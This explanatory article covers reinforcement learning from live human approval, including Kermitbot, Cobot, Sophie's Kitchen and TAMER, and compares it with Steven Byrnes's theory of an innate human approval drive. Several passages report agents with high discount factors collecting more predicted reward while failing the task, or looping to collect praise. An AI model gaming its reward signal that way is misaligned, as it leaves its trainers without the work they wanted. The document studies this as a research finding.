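# Training agents on live human approval, and how far it resembles an innate drive for approval

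## Live approval as a training signal: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that gives out the reward, such as a point for winning a game. In some systems a person, the trainer, supplies the reward instead by watching the program act and signalling approval or disapproval as it goes. The program, or agent, changes its behaviour in response. Since about 2000, researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and a character in an online chat world. The method at least superficially resembles the way people respond to one another's praise and blame, and according to one theory of human motivation, people have a built-in drive that works in a comparable way.

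In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small online jobs for pay, to help train "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog that could not find water. Each trainer watched in a web browser as the robot moved through a maze of 30 cells, one of which held the water. About every 0.8 seconds, the robot moved up, down, left or right, or hit a wall and stayed where it was. The quickest route to the water took 19 moves. Trainers could not steer the robot, but they could press the slash key to reward it, which made the screen flash blue, or the z key to punish it, which made the screen flash red. Several quick presses sent a stronger signal than one.

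The software records each press as +1 or −1, but Knox and Stone did not tell the trainers this. They asked the trainers to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible, and promised extra pay to those whose robots ended up in the better half. Trainers could decide for themselves how to use the keys. They might praise every move they would have made themselves, or save a burst of praise for when the robot reached the water.

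In reinforcement learning terms, the robot's cell in this maze is its state, and each of the four moves is an action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Reward is the number that follows an action, and it is called human reward when it records a trainer's approval or disapproval. Because people take a moment to react, the software has to work out which move the trainer was judging with each keypress. Knox and Stone's program assigned each press to what the robot had been doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier. From these records it built a reward model, a learned function that predicts the trainer's reward for any move in any cell, including moves the trainer has not yet judged.

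An agent usually has to care about more than the next reward. Its return is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future reward counts. Suppose the trainer presses the reward key once, on the last of the 19 moves. At the starting cell, that press is worth 0.83 if γ is 0.99, 0.15 if γ is 0.9, and less than 0.002 if γ is 0.7. If γ is 0, it is worth nothing, because the agent seeks only the reward for its present action. Agents with γ at or near 0 are called myopic.

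The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. In a maze like this one, where each move has a predictable result, the value of a cell equals the reward for the next move plus γ times the value of the cell it leads to. With γ at 0.9 and a single +1 for stepping into the water, the cell next to the water has a value of 1, the cell before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Praise at the end of the route raises the values of the cells before it, so an agent that compares values can find its way from cells where nobody ever praised it. Knox and Stone's program recalculated the values of all 30 cells about forty times between moves, so a keypress could change the robot's course almost immediately.

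γ also determines how much work the trainer must do. A myopic agent needs feedback on each kind of move because it has no other way to tell good moves from bad ones. With a high γ, the trainer could in principle reward the agent only for reaching the goal and let it find the route itself.

Whether a task is episodic or continuing also matters a good deal. In an episodic task, the episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, the water. The robot starts again from the first cell, and the rewards it earns from then on don't count towards the return of its earlier moves. In a continuing task, the robot also goes back to the first cell, but the rewards from later trips do count towards the return of earlier moves. The trainer sees the same thing on the screen in both cases.

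### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

The agent in the maze has a learning objective, which is to maximise its return from human reward. The trainer has a task objective, which is for the agent to find water, and the agent has access to this objective only through the trainer's keypresses. Knox and Stone therefore judge training by both how well the agent collects reward and how well the resulting behaviour serves the trainer's purpose.

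An agent can maximize the trainer's reward without doing what the trainer wants. Suppose the trainer wants the robot to reach the water quickly, but gives +1 for reaching it and nothing for any other move, in an episodic task with the discount factor γ set to 1. The robot's return is 1 whether it takes 19 moves or 1,900, so both trips are optimal under the learning objective, even though the trainer prefers the shorter one. Setting γ a little below 1 fixes this case because later rewards then count for less, but the agent's designer chooses γ, and the trainer may know nothing about it.

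The gap also appears with rewards given by real people. Mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one of them. Knox and Stone took recordings of 19 people who had trained a mountain-car agent in an earlier study, fitted a reward model to each person's recording, and let new agents learn from the models under a range of discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, the agents for all 19 models got the worst possible score because they failed to reach the hilltop within the 400 steps allowed. Yet each collected more predicted reward per episode, which is what it was trained to maximize, than the corresponding agent with γ at 0.

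Knox and Stone caution that the 19 people were training a myopic agent when they pressed the keys, and might have pressed them differently had they watched a far-sighted agent go wrong. The later maze sessions avoided this problem because a trainer was present throughout, and agents with high discount factors still did worse when the task was episodic.

### Live training, offline preference training and the approval drive

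In live training, a human trainer gives reward while the agent acts, and the reward changes the agent's behaviour at once. The trainer sees the change and responds to it. One trainer in the maze study, whose robot had γ at 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked, so the trainer and the robot were adapting to each other. The best-known methods of this kind are TAMER, which predicts the trainer's approval, and COACH, which treats approval as a judgement of improvement.

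The instructions given to trainers show roughly what the signal is supposed to mean. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, which introduced TAMER, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train a Tetris player by pressing p for positive and n for negative. They told trainers to signal which moves they approved and disapproved of, and to judge a piece only after it had landed. If the player never made the move a trainer wanted, they suggested giving little praise until it did, then rewarding the move heavily. Trainers on the mountain-car task had to press a key immediately after the behaviour they were judging, never in anticipation of it. At the end they watched the car run at high speed, and if it got stuck, they slowed it down and went back to punishing.

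In offline preference training, people give their judgements before the agent is trained, usually by comparing two outputs and picking the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices and train the agent against that model. Chatbot developers have used this approach widely. Live training can also use a reward model, as the program in the maze did, but offline training has no person who watches the agent as it learns and can respond to what it does next.

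The approval drive is a proposed innate part of human motivation that makes others' approval feel good and their disapproval feel bad. The version most closely linked to machine learning is in Steven Byrnes's *Social drives 2*. Byrnes holds that the brain has a reward function, much like a reinforcement-learning agent's, with dozens of rules such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". He calls one of these rules "Approval Reward". It responds to how other people, especially friends and people we admire, seem to feel about us, and merely imagining their reaction can trigger it.

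If that is right, an agent trained on approval is a crude working model of something in people, and we might learn about human failures from its failures. Live training looks like the better model of the two, because people also praise and blame each other for things they have just seen. But Kermitbot is rewarded when somebody else presses a key, whereas on Byrnes's account the brain produces its own reward from how it reads other people, and can do so when nobody else is in the room.

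The comparison also has a practical motive. Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, wonder whether a built-in approval reward would make these systems safer. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, another of Byrnes's essays, one reader suggested that such a reward might supply most of the alignment needed. Byrnes replied that he had "strong concerns" that it would not work on artificial general intelligence, though he had no proof that it could not.

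### Cobot and the early robots

An early public trial of live training took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. It is laid out as a mansion, where users chat and type commands such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on one another. A program called Cobot had been in its Living Room since 1999, but it only answered when someone addressed it. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported in 2001 on what happened when they let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions, including keeping quiet, raising a topic, starting a word game known as a roll call, remarking on the mood of the room, and introducing two users to each other. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" in response. The software also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment.

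Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on 3,171, about one in twenty. Because feedback was so sparse, Isbell and colleagues had the program learn a separate policy for each user and then mix the policies of whoever was present. This also stopped the most active trainers from dominating Cobot's behaviour. Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, while one, User M, did so 594 times. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for random choice among the nine actions. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls when M was in the room and away from them when M left. For most users, however, the learned policy stayed close to random choice. The evidence that Cobot learned anyone's tastes therefore comes from a handful of people, and nobody can rerun the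 experiment on the same community.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. In most reinforcement learning this would mean that the agent was getting worse, but Isbell and colleagues give two reasons to think Cobot was not. The first, based mostly on their own experience of LambdaMOO, is that its users prize novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by October. The second, which has better support, is that satisfied users stopped bothering to give feedback. User M and another devoted trainer both gave less of it even as Cobot's behaviour came to match their preferences. The amount of reward was a poor guide to Cobot's improvement, as it was to the performance of the mountain-car agents, which collected more reward while they failed at the task.

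*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how the program affected the users around it. Cobot kept statistics on who interacted with whom, and users began to compete for a higher place on its list of favourite playmates. Others complained about the noise. The researchers gave users a command to silence Cobot and let some regulars order it to ignore particular people.

In 2008, Thomaz and Breazeal published a study in which people trained an agent on a simulated cooking task. Over the next few years, other groups trained a robot by voice and a controller for an artificial limb. Knox and Stone later reviewed these projects and were the first to notice that nearly all of them used low discount factors (γ), which meant the agents gave little weight to later rewards. Programmers who write the reward rule themselves rarely set γ below 0.9. Cobot's was 0.7, the cooking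 agent's 0.75, the voice-trained robot's 0.9 and TAMER's 0. The limb controller seems to be an exception at 0.99, but its time steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of an immediate one.

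## How the human drive for approval is thought to work

When someone impresses a friend, their brain receives only light and sound and has to turn these into a good feeling, whereas the robot's software receives a number when a trainer presses the reward key. Steven Byrnes proposed a mechanism for how the brain does this in his 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and used it a year later to explain Approval Reward.

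Byrnes divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala and learns its contents during a person's lifetime, and a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose workings the genes specify. Innate drives such as hunger belong to the Steering Subsystem, but everything a person knows about friends, bosses and reputations is stored in the Learning Subsystem, as patterns of activity that carry no labels. If Jun tells Ana that Xiu finds her cute, some pattern in Ana's cortex encodes the news. For a drive for approval to work, that pattern must somehow set off an innate reaction. Byrnes calls the question of how it does so the symbol grounding problem.

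### From a smile to a reward

Suppose Ana's colleague Zoe has just read Ana's report and looks up at her, smiling. On Byrnes's account, detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a gaze, and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, Ana's attention shifts from the state of her own body to Zoe. Ana's brain has learned over the years to connect its concepts of pleasure, stress and pain with her own bodily reactions, but in that moment those concepts reflect Zoe's feelings, because Ana is thinking about Zoe. The concept of pleasure becomes active and sends its usual signal to the hypothalamus. Because the "another person" signal is on at the same time, the circuit registers the pleasure as Zoe's.

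Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he concedes that the name may overstate what happens. It requires only that thinking of Zoe makes Ana think of pleasure, not that Ana imagines herself in Zoe's place.

What Zoe's pleasure then does to Ana depends on whether Ana's brain has Zoe down as a friend or an enemy, and on Ana's arousal, a brief jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws this as a circuit, which reduces to a rough formula:

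reward = f × a × p

Here f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, a is the level of arousal, and p is how pleased the other person seems, negative if they seem displeased. So a friend's displeasure hurts, while an enemy's is gratifying. Ana may feel equally warm towards her neighbour and her boss, but her boss's frown hurts more because her level of arousal is higher when they meet. The multiplication is a simplification, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can feel bad whatever the other person's mood.

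So far this explains why Ana would want Zoe to be happy, which is compassion. Byrnes explains approval by looking at when the circuit is most active. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with Ana, turns to face her, or walks up and says "hey". At these moments the other person is usually thinking about Ana. She therefore learns to want Zoe to be pleased with her in particular, without any extra machinery in the brain. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes splits the circuit's output into four kinds of reward: Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward with friends, and Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward with enemies.

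Byrnes used to think that people crave someone's admiration in proportion to how much they admire that person. He now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel, which would explain why people care so much about the opinion of a boss they only mildly like. His evidence for this is everyday observation. For instance, his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but cared very little about that of a four-year-old who idolised him.

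The circuit also has to work when nobody else is there. Someone who fears spiders will jump on hearing that one is behind them, because their brain has learned to predict the reaction from the idea of a spider, and the prediction sets off the reaction. In the same way, the thought of Zoe being impressed can produce some of the reward that her smile would. Byrnes describes the imagined reward as a faint echo of the real one, but it is available at any moment, and he suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day without noticing.

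Byrnes is sure of the division between the two subsystems and of the innate detectors, and fairly confident about the role of attention, but he calls the circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that would distinguish friend from enemy. Byrnes guesses that they are among the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus, a region on which there is almost no human data. He suggests that experimenters start by tracing where signals from the brainstem's face detector go. He still presents his answer as a sketch in a preprint of the essay, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

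One of Byrnes's predictions could be tested without finding any neurons. If a person barely reacts to a voice in the distance but does react to eye contact, the circuit will mostly fire when other people are paying attention to her, and she should end up caring more about being admired than about others' welfare. Byrnes therefore expects people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to tend to favour status over compassion. He says he has not checked this, and that other factors could easily outweigh the effect.

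### Credit, status, norms and pride

Byrnes uses this one reward to explain a wide range of behaviour. The simplest case is praise or blame for something a person has done. People want to help their friends because getting credit from them feels good. For the same reason, people also claim credit for others' work, pretend not to have noticed problems, sugar-coat bad news and flatter. Whether they help or do one of these other things depends on what the other person can see.

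People can also be pleased to see someone without any particular act in mind. Byrnes uses "seeking prestige" to mean wanting this kind of general regard. Some theorists treat prestige as the goal behind everything else, so that a person who brings Zoe good news does it to rise in her esteem. Byrnes thinks the person finds Zoe's happiness rewarding in itself and gains her esteem as a by-product, though he admits the two theories predict much the same behaviour. He treats dominance separately, as the product of a possible drive to be feared.

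People follow norms because they want to live in a way that their friends and the people they admire would approve of. The drive for approval does not determine which norms they adopt. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Byrnes suspects that self-declared rebels usually follow norms too, taken from film characters or historical figures they admire.

Norm enforcement is harder to explain. Byrnes first argued that people punish dishonesty to show those they admire that they themselves value honesty. A reader objected that this works only if everybody already takes punishment as a sign of the punisher's values, so approval could sustain the practice but could not have started it. Byrnes replied that punishment begins with ordinary conflict. If two sisters want different dinners and their parents must pick one, each makes the other's evening worse and temporarily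 becomes her enemy. Onlookers learn that people get angry at those who do things they think are bad, and after that anyone can use anger to show their values. The explanation remains incomplete because Byrnes has not worked out the first step, in which a friend becomes an enemy.

On this account, pride is the approval of an imagined audience. If Ana's friends like baggy jeans, she can enjoy wearing hers even on a day when she meets none of them. Similarly, Byrnes feels an urge to reread one of his essays after someone he respects compliments it. He thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

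He extends the idea to self-image. Thinking about oneself partly means thinking about how one looks to others, so people tend to regard the desires their friends admire as truly their own. Someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will call the reading a bad habit if their friends admire walkers, but will blame the walks on restlessness if their friends admire readers. They will also use willpower to strengthen whichever desire their friends approve of.

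The reward depends on how other people seem to feel, which can be very different from how they do feel. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs Byrnes to watch him beat the boss in a video game. Byrnes tells the boy before and after that he doesn't care, but the boy beams with joy anyway. Byrnes thinks the boy finds the victory thrilling and his brain assigns the same thrill to anyone who sees it.

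People can also escape disapproval without changing what they do. They can stop paying attention to the critic, come to see the critic as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the critic is pleased. They can also find new friends who share their tastes. Powerful people are freer than most to choose their company, which Byrnes thinks is part of why they so often surround themselves with flatterers.

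### Experiments on approval as a reward

Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested whether approval affects the brain and behaviour in the way other rewards do. Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned the brains of 19 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The subjects received money in one experiment and learned of their good reputation with others in another (*Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, 2008). Both rewards activated the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is central to reward, and the active areas overlapped. Izuma and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the brain values very different rewards in a "common neural currency".

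*Praise = money?* (2008), a press release from Sadato's institute, the National Institute for Physiological Sciences, linked the result to the theory that people are nice to others to gain approval, much as they work for a salary. The scans show what happens when people receive approval, but they don't show how often people act in order to get it.

They also provide little evidence about whether the drive is innate. Money activates the striatum too, so a reward whose appeal is entirely learned can produce the same pattern. The subjects had also had a lifetime to learn that a good reputation brings benefits. The experiment does not test Byrnes's proposed mechanism either, because his theory places the circuit mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and treats the striatum as part of the Learning Subsystem.

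Later work supports the overlap between social and monetary reward but complicates it. According to *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a 2024 paper on psychosis, social and monetary incentives activated a shared network that included the lower part of the striatum. In *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, a 2025 paper, the upper part of the striatum responded when people anticipated either kind of reward, while receiving the reward mainly activated areas towards the back of the cortex. The overlap may therefore have more to do with expecting approval than with getting it.

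The review *The role of the striatum in social behavior* cites a study by Izuma and colleagues in which a good reputation did not raise striatal activity in people diagnosed with autism. The review suggests that autistic people are insensitive to social rewards. Byrnes offers a nearly opposite explanation, which also fits the scans, for why many autistic people seem to care less about being admired. He thinks eye contact and direct attention overwhelm them, so they avoid the situations in which other people learn to crave approval.

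A task that Jones and colleagues introduced in 2011 deals more directly with learning. Participants met several peers who gave them positive feedback with different probabilities, and had to learn from experience what to expect from each. Researchers have modelled this with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard equation for learning from reward:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (feedback − old expectation)

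The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one surprise changes the expectation. If Ana expects approval from a peer half the time (an expectation of 0.5) and α is 0.2, one approval, counted as 1, raises her expectation to 0.6, and one snub, counted as 0, lowers it to 0.4. Jones and colleagues found that adults came to respond faster to the peers who approved more often, and to like them more. People can evidently learn from acceptance much as they learn from other rewards. But the rule assumes a value for the feedback, and would apply equally well if people had learned that value.

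The largest body of data comes from social media. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums, for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. It modelled posting as an animal pressing a lever, with likes as the food. In this model, posting again at once takes effort, while waiting means missing likes. Suppose the penalty for effort is C/τ and the penalty for waiting is τR, where τ is the waiting time, R is the average rate of likes and C is a constant. The total is smallest when τ is the square root of C/R, so a user whose likes arrive four times as fast should wait half as long between posts.

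People tended to post sooner when likes were coming in faster. For about 70% of the Instagram users, a model that learned from likes explained the timing of posts better than one in which each user posted at a fixed average rate. Past likes also helped predict the timing of later posts on all four sites. To test whether likes caused the change in timing, Lindström and colleagues varied the rate of likes in an online experiment with 176 people on an imitation social network. They found that likes did affect how soon people posted.

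However, the fixed-rate model was a weak comparison, and the learning model did not fit better for about 30% of the Instagram users. Likes can also bring money on Instagram, so the researchers added the forums, where that motive is weaker. The model covers only when people post, not what they post. An earlier study that Lindström and colleagues cite suggests that this matters, because users whose posts had received negative ratings went on to write worse posts, whereas learning theory predicts better ones. The heart icon is a recent invention, and people must learn what it stands for before it can reward them. The study does not show whether the approval it stands for is rewarding innately or through experience.

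### Is the drive innate?

The alternative to an innate drive is a learned one. In the maze, the cells on the way to the water gained value from the reward that followed. A parent's smile could gain value in the same way if food, warmth and play usually follow it. Since nearly every child depends on other people, nearly every child would learn to value approval, and the result would look like an instinct.

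Byrnes considers this possibility, which he calls convergent learning, and rejects it. He points out that children seek admiration early and reliably, that people differ a good deal in how much they care about it, and that most can't stop caring even when nothing else depends on it. He also thinks that, because of how the brain learns, people want something for its own sake only if an innate reward has regularly followed it within a second or so. Otherwise they must have a further goal consciously in mind, and people who enjoy a compliment are seldom thinking about its long-term benefits.

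Byrnes also points to sociopaths, who he says feel little or no Approval Reward and are unusually willing to make others pity them. Pity can win favours but brings no admiration, so someone who had learned to value approval only as a means to other things might behave this way. This evidence is thin, because it rests on a psychologist's account of her patients' stories and on two people Byrnes has known. The early onset of approval-seeking does not settle whether the drive is innate or learned either, because infants start learning about their parents from birth.

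Psychologists have had a similar argument about norms. Many who study the evolution of human behaviour think that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for learning and enforcing social rules. They point out that three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and that six-year-olds will give something up to punish someone who divides things unfairly between two others. Adults share money with strangers in anonymous one-off games, and tip in restaurants they will never return to.

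Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, proposes a different division between what people inherit and what they learn. In her view, people inherit the automatic processes behind norm-following, such as reinforcement learning, but these are general-purpose and exist in many species. Children build the explicit processes through social interaction. These processes are specific to norms, and people use them to reason and comment on what others ought to do. She calls the result a "cognitive gadget", a mental tool that culture passes on. Heyes offers this as a theory to test against the older one, and complains that supporters of the two theories seldom engage with each other's evidence.

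Byrnes's view is closer to Heyes's than the word "innate" suggests. The drive he proposes is not specialised for norms, and he thinks people learn what the norms are. Heyes's wider theory also allows for some inherited social motivation. They could therefore agree that the brain has no module for norms but disagree about whether other people's approval is rewarding from the start.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, explains the spread of norms through ordinary praise and blame. Its central argument is that learning from other people's approval is safer and easier than learning from the consequences of one's own actions. A child who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating one may die, while a child whose parent scolds them is only upset. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the soil, the weather or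 the technique was at fault, but an experienced neighbour can frown at the technique while the farmer is using it. The frown is immediate and responds to a particular act. Feedback from a trainer who watches an agent and presses a key has the same advantage.

The paper acknowledges that its argument works only if the learner can trust the teacher's disapproval, which requires their interests to roughly coincide, as those of a parent and child usually do. It also proposes how general-purpose learning could make approval rewarding. But it allows that natural selection may have acted on this process, especially among early foragers, who could carry few belongings and for whom a good reputation might have been their most valuable possession. If selection did make people quicker to find approval rewarding, the drive would be partly learned and partly inherited.

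A clear test of whether the drive is innate or learned would check if approval stays rewarding after it stops leading to anything else, because a learned value should fade. The anonymous games don't test this well, since each lasts only a few minutes, after a lifetime in which reputation mattered. Byrnes himself expects people to keep following norms for a while when nobody can see them, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which somebody could. The results of the games are therefore equally consistent with an innate drive and a learned one, and the dispute remains open.

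### Features a machine could have or lack

If Byrnes's account is roughly right, whether the drive is innate or learned, it has several features that an artificial version might or might not share:

- The reward comes from a person's own reading of how others feel, which can be mistaken.
- It concerns feelings about oneself or one's actions, and can be negative as well as positive.
- Its size depends on how much the other person seems to matter, and its sign on whether they are a friend or an enemy.
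- It follows the act or the thought almost immediately.
- Imagined approval can trigger it, so it works in private.
- It shapes which of their own desires people endorse, as well as what they do.
- People can influence whose reactions they face, and can avoid or discount disapproval.
- It competes with the brain's other innate drives.

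## What people reward when they train an agent

Programs that learn from a trainer usually treat each reward as a judgement of what the agent has just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people use reward that way in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They watched 18 people train Sophie, a character in a computer game they had built, to bake a cake.

Sophie stands in a kitchen, surrounded by a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use one object on another. To bake a cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, tip the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a one-point penalty and send Sophie back to the beginning. The kitchen has about 10,000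 possible states, compared with 30 in the Kermitbot maze.

Players sent rewards by dragging the mouse up for a positive message, which made a bar greener, or down for a negative one, which made it redder. The software recorded each reward as a number between −1 and 1, and Sophie kept moving while players did this. Players could also click on an object as they sent a reward, to show that the message was about that object. According to the instructions, all of these messages were feedback, and players could not tell Sophie what to do. The software treated a reward for an object like any other reward. The researchers had added the option only to find out what people were trying to say.

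Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake it could then bake alone. All but one succeeded, though their strategies greatly affected how long it took, according to *Sophie’s Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of its own project.

### Rewarding what the agent has not done yet

Sophie's program used a standard method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state, and updates the estimate after the action:

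new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best next estimate − old estimate)

The 0.75 is the discount factor γ, and the "best next estimate" is the highest estimate for any action available in the new state. Suppose all the estimates are 0. Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, and a player clicks on the bowl and sends a full green bar, intending it to mean "pick this up next". The program adds 0.3 to its estimate for putting the spoon back, so Sophie is now more likely to do that again in the same situation and has learned nothing about the bowl.

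The players often sent messages like this one. To measure how often, Thomaz and colleagues looked at positive rewards for the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl on the shelf is not a step towards a cake, so they took these rewards to be guidance about what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 players gave at least one. For eight players, fewer than half of the rewards for objects concerned the object that Sophie had last used. Many players said in interviews that they had clicked on objects to show Sophie what to use or avoid.

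These figures probably overstate how much people guide an agent in other settings. Some players said they had never understood what the object rewards meant, so part of what looks like guidance may be confusion. The interface also encouraged people to point at objects by giving them a way to do it. Many players gave up on object rewards once they noticed they had no special effect. The experiment shows that most people will try to use reward as guidance, but it doesn't measure what share of their reward is guidance when they have only two keys.

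A later version of the game gave some players a separate way to direct Sophie's attention. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article on the whole project, reports that Sophie then needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. The players had useful advice that they could not convey well through the ordinary reward signal.

People also seem to prefer other teaching methods when they have them. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues describe an experiment in which teachers could demonstrate a task, explain concepts by example, test the pupil or give it feedback. The pupil seemed to be a computer program, but a person controlled it. None of the teachers relied on feedback alone, and 58% of those who used it did so only after testing the pupil. In that setting, teachers used approval mainly to tell the pupil how well it had learned something taught by other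 means.

### Judging an action by where it leads

A reward given after an action can also be about the future. A player may praise Sophie after she picks up the eggs, but the eggs matter only because of the cake. TAMER is based on the assumption that trainers judge actions in this way. Knox and colleagues write that a trainer "considers the long-term impact" of what the agent does, so a single reward already accounts for later consequences. Under this assumption, the program doesn't need to add up future rewards.

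Knox and colleagues state this as an insight behind TAMER but do not test it. The kitchen experiment gives it some indirect support. Players sent 0.77 rewards per action on average, and most of those actions came long before there was a cake, so players must have been judging the steps by something other than the finished result. But they could have done so just by comparing each step with a recipe they had in mind, without working out what the step would lead to. They might also have been judging whether Sophie was doing better than before, which is how COACH interprets approval.

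When the trainer knows the right way to do the task, it is hard to tell whether they reward a step for its consequences or for matching a recipe, because the step that matches the recipe also has the best consequences. But if the agent found a good method the trainer had not thought of, a trainer who judged consequences would praise it, provided they could see where it led, and one who was checking a recipe would not.

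### More praise than blame

A trainer may also praise an agent to encourage it to keep going, whatever it has just done. Thomaz and colleagues raised this possibility because, on average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. This average counts each player equally, however many rewards they sent.

According to Knox and Stone, 16 of the 18 players already showed the bias toward praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. This counts against the researchers' first explanation, that Sophie had earned the praise by improving.

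Knox and Stone found the same positivity bias in recordings of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on mountain car. This time they compared the total value of each person's positive and negative rewards. The positive total was larger for 45 of the trainers, and the two totals were equal for the other. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive than negative reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines per game, and many of those agents averaged less than one.

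If this praise is encouragement, the agent learns the wrong thing from it, because the software records "keep trying" and "that was the right move" as the same positive number. Interviews by Thomaz and colleagues gave this explanation some support, since several players said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have felt bad about criticising it. The researchers planned a version of the game in which players could send general encouragement ("Doing good Sophie!") separately from comments on a particular action. According to MacQuarrie, players who could aim rewards at Sophie itself gave positive and negative rewards in more equal amounts, which suggests that some of the extra praise in the original game was encouragement.

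The positive reward can't all have been encouragement, judging by an experiment that Knox and colleagues ran for another purpose. They told 27 people that they were teaching an agent to play Tetris, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning to play. Both groups gave more positive than negative reward, even though a recording can't be encouraged. Some people may be polite even to a recording, or may reward acceptable moves and give no feedback on bad ones.

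Thomaz and colleagues also suggested that players stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie seemed to ignore them. When a Q-learning agent receives a red bar, it lowers an estimate but shows no immediate reaction. The researchers made a version in which Sophie responded to a negative reward by reversing its last action where possible, such as putting down an object it had just picked up. MacQuarrie reports that players felt less ignored and that Sophie learned faster. This shows that the lack of a reaction was a problem for trainers, but not that it caused the bias.

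There is better evidence that the agent's behaviour affects the balance of praise and blame. In the first of the Kermitbot studies, which used an episodic task, Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to robots with different discount factors (γ). With γ at 0, all ten trainers gave more praise than blame. With γ at 0.7, five of eight did, two gave more blame and one gave equal amounts. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most trainers gave more blame than praise. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to reflect the trainers' characters. Robots with a high γ tended to go round in loops collecting praise, which gave their trainers more to criticise.

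So people tend to start with a positivity bias, but they can abandon it if the agent behaves badly enough. The exact percentages probably depend a good deal on the task and the kind of learner. All of these results also come from people training a game character or a simulated robot, where overly generous praise harms nobody.

### What makes people give more feedback

Thomaz and colleagues found that their players gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of the session. By the third quarter, many players were sending about one reward for every action. The researchers had expected them to lose interest, as Cobot's users had, who gave it less feedback as the months went by.

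The players said they sent more rewards once they realised that the rewards were working, even without an immediate response. Sophie explored more or less at random at first, and what it had learned usually became visible only when it started again after a failure. Many players described it as learning in stages. A Q-learning agent such as Sophie benefits more from early rewards, so the players gave the least feedback when it would have helped most.

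Trainers may still tire. The players had a single paid session that they could end when they liked, while Cobot's users were unpaid and had months to get bored. Cobot's decline does not demonstrate fatigue, since its users may have been satisfied. To separate fatigue from satisfaction, researchers would need to follow people over a long period while the agent's performance stayed the same.

When Knox and colleagues had people train an agent to play Tetris, those who knew they were teaching gave feedback about as often as those who thought they were only critiquing a recording, and their agents played about equally well. The researchers calculated odds of more than four to one that the belief made no real difference to either. Some of them had expected satisfaction to reduce feedback here too, with people who knew they were teaching stopping once the agent played reasonably well. In that case,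 it might have been better to let trainers think they were critiquing a recording.

The wording of the instructions seems to have mattered more. The researchers told trainers in that experiment to press a key if the agent "has made" a good or bad move. In the next experiment, they told trainers to press a key if they felt it was "necessary" to reward or punish the agent, and people responded less often. The two experiments used different groups of people, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that trainers sometimes give no feedback because of how they understood the job, rather than because of anything the agent did.

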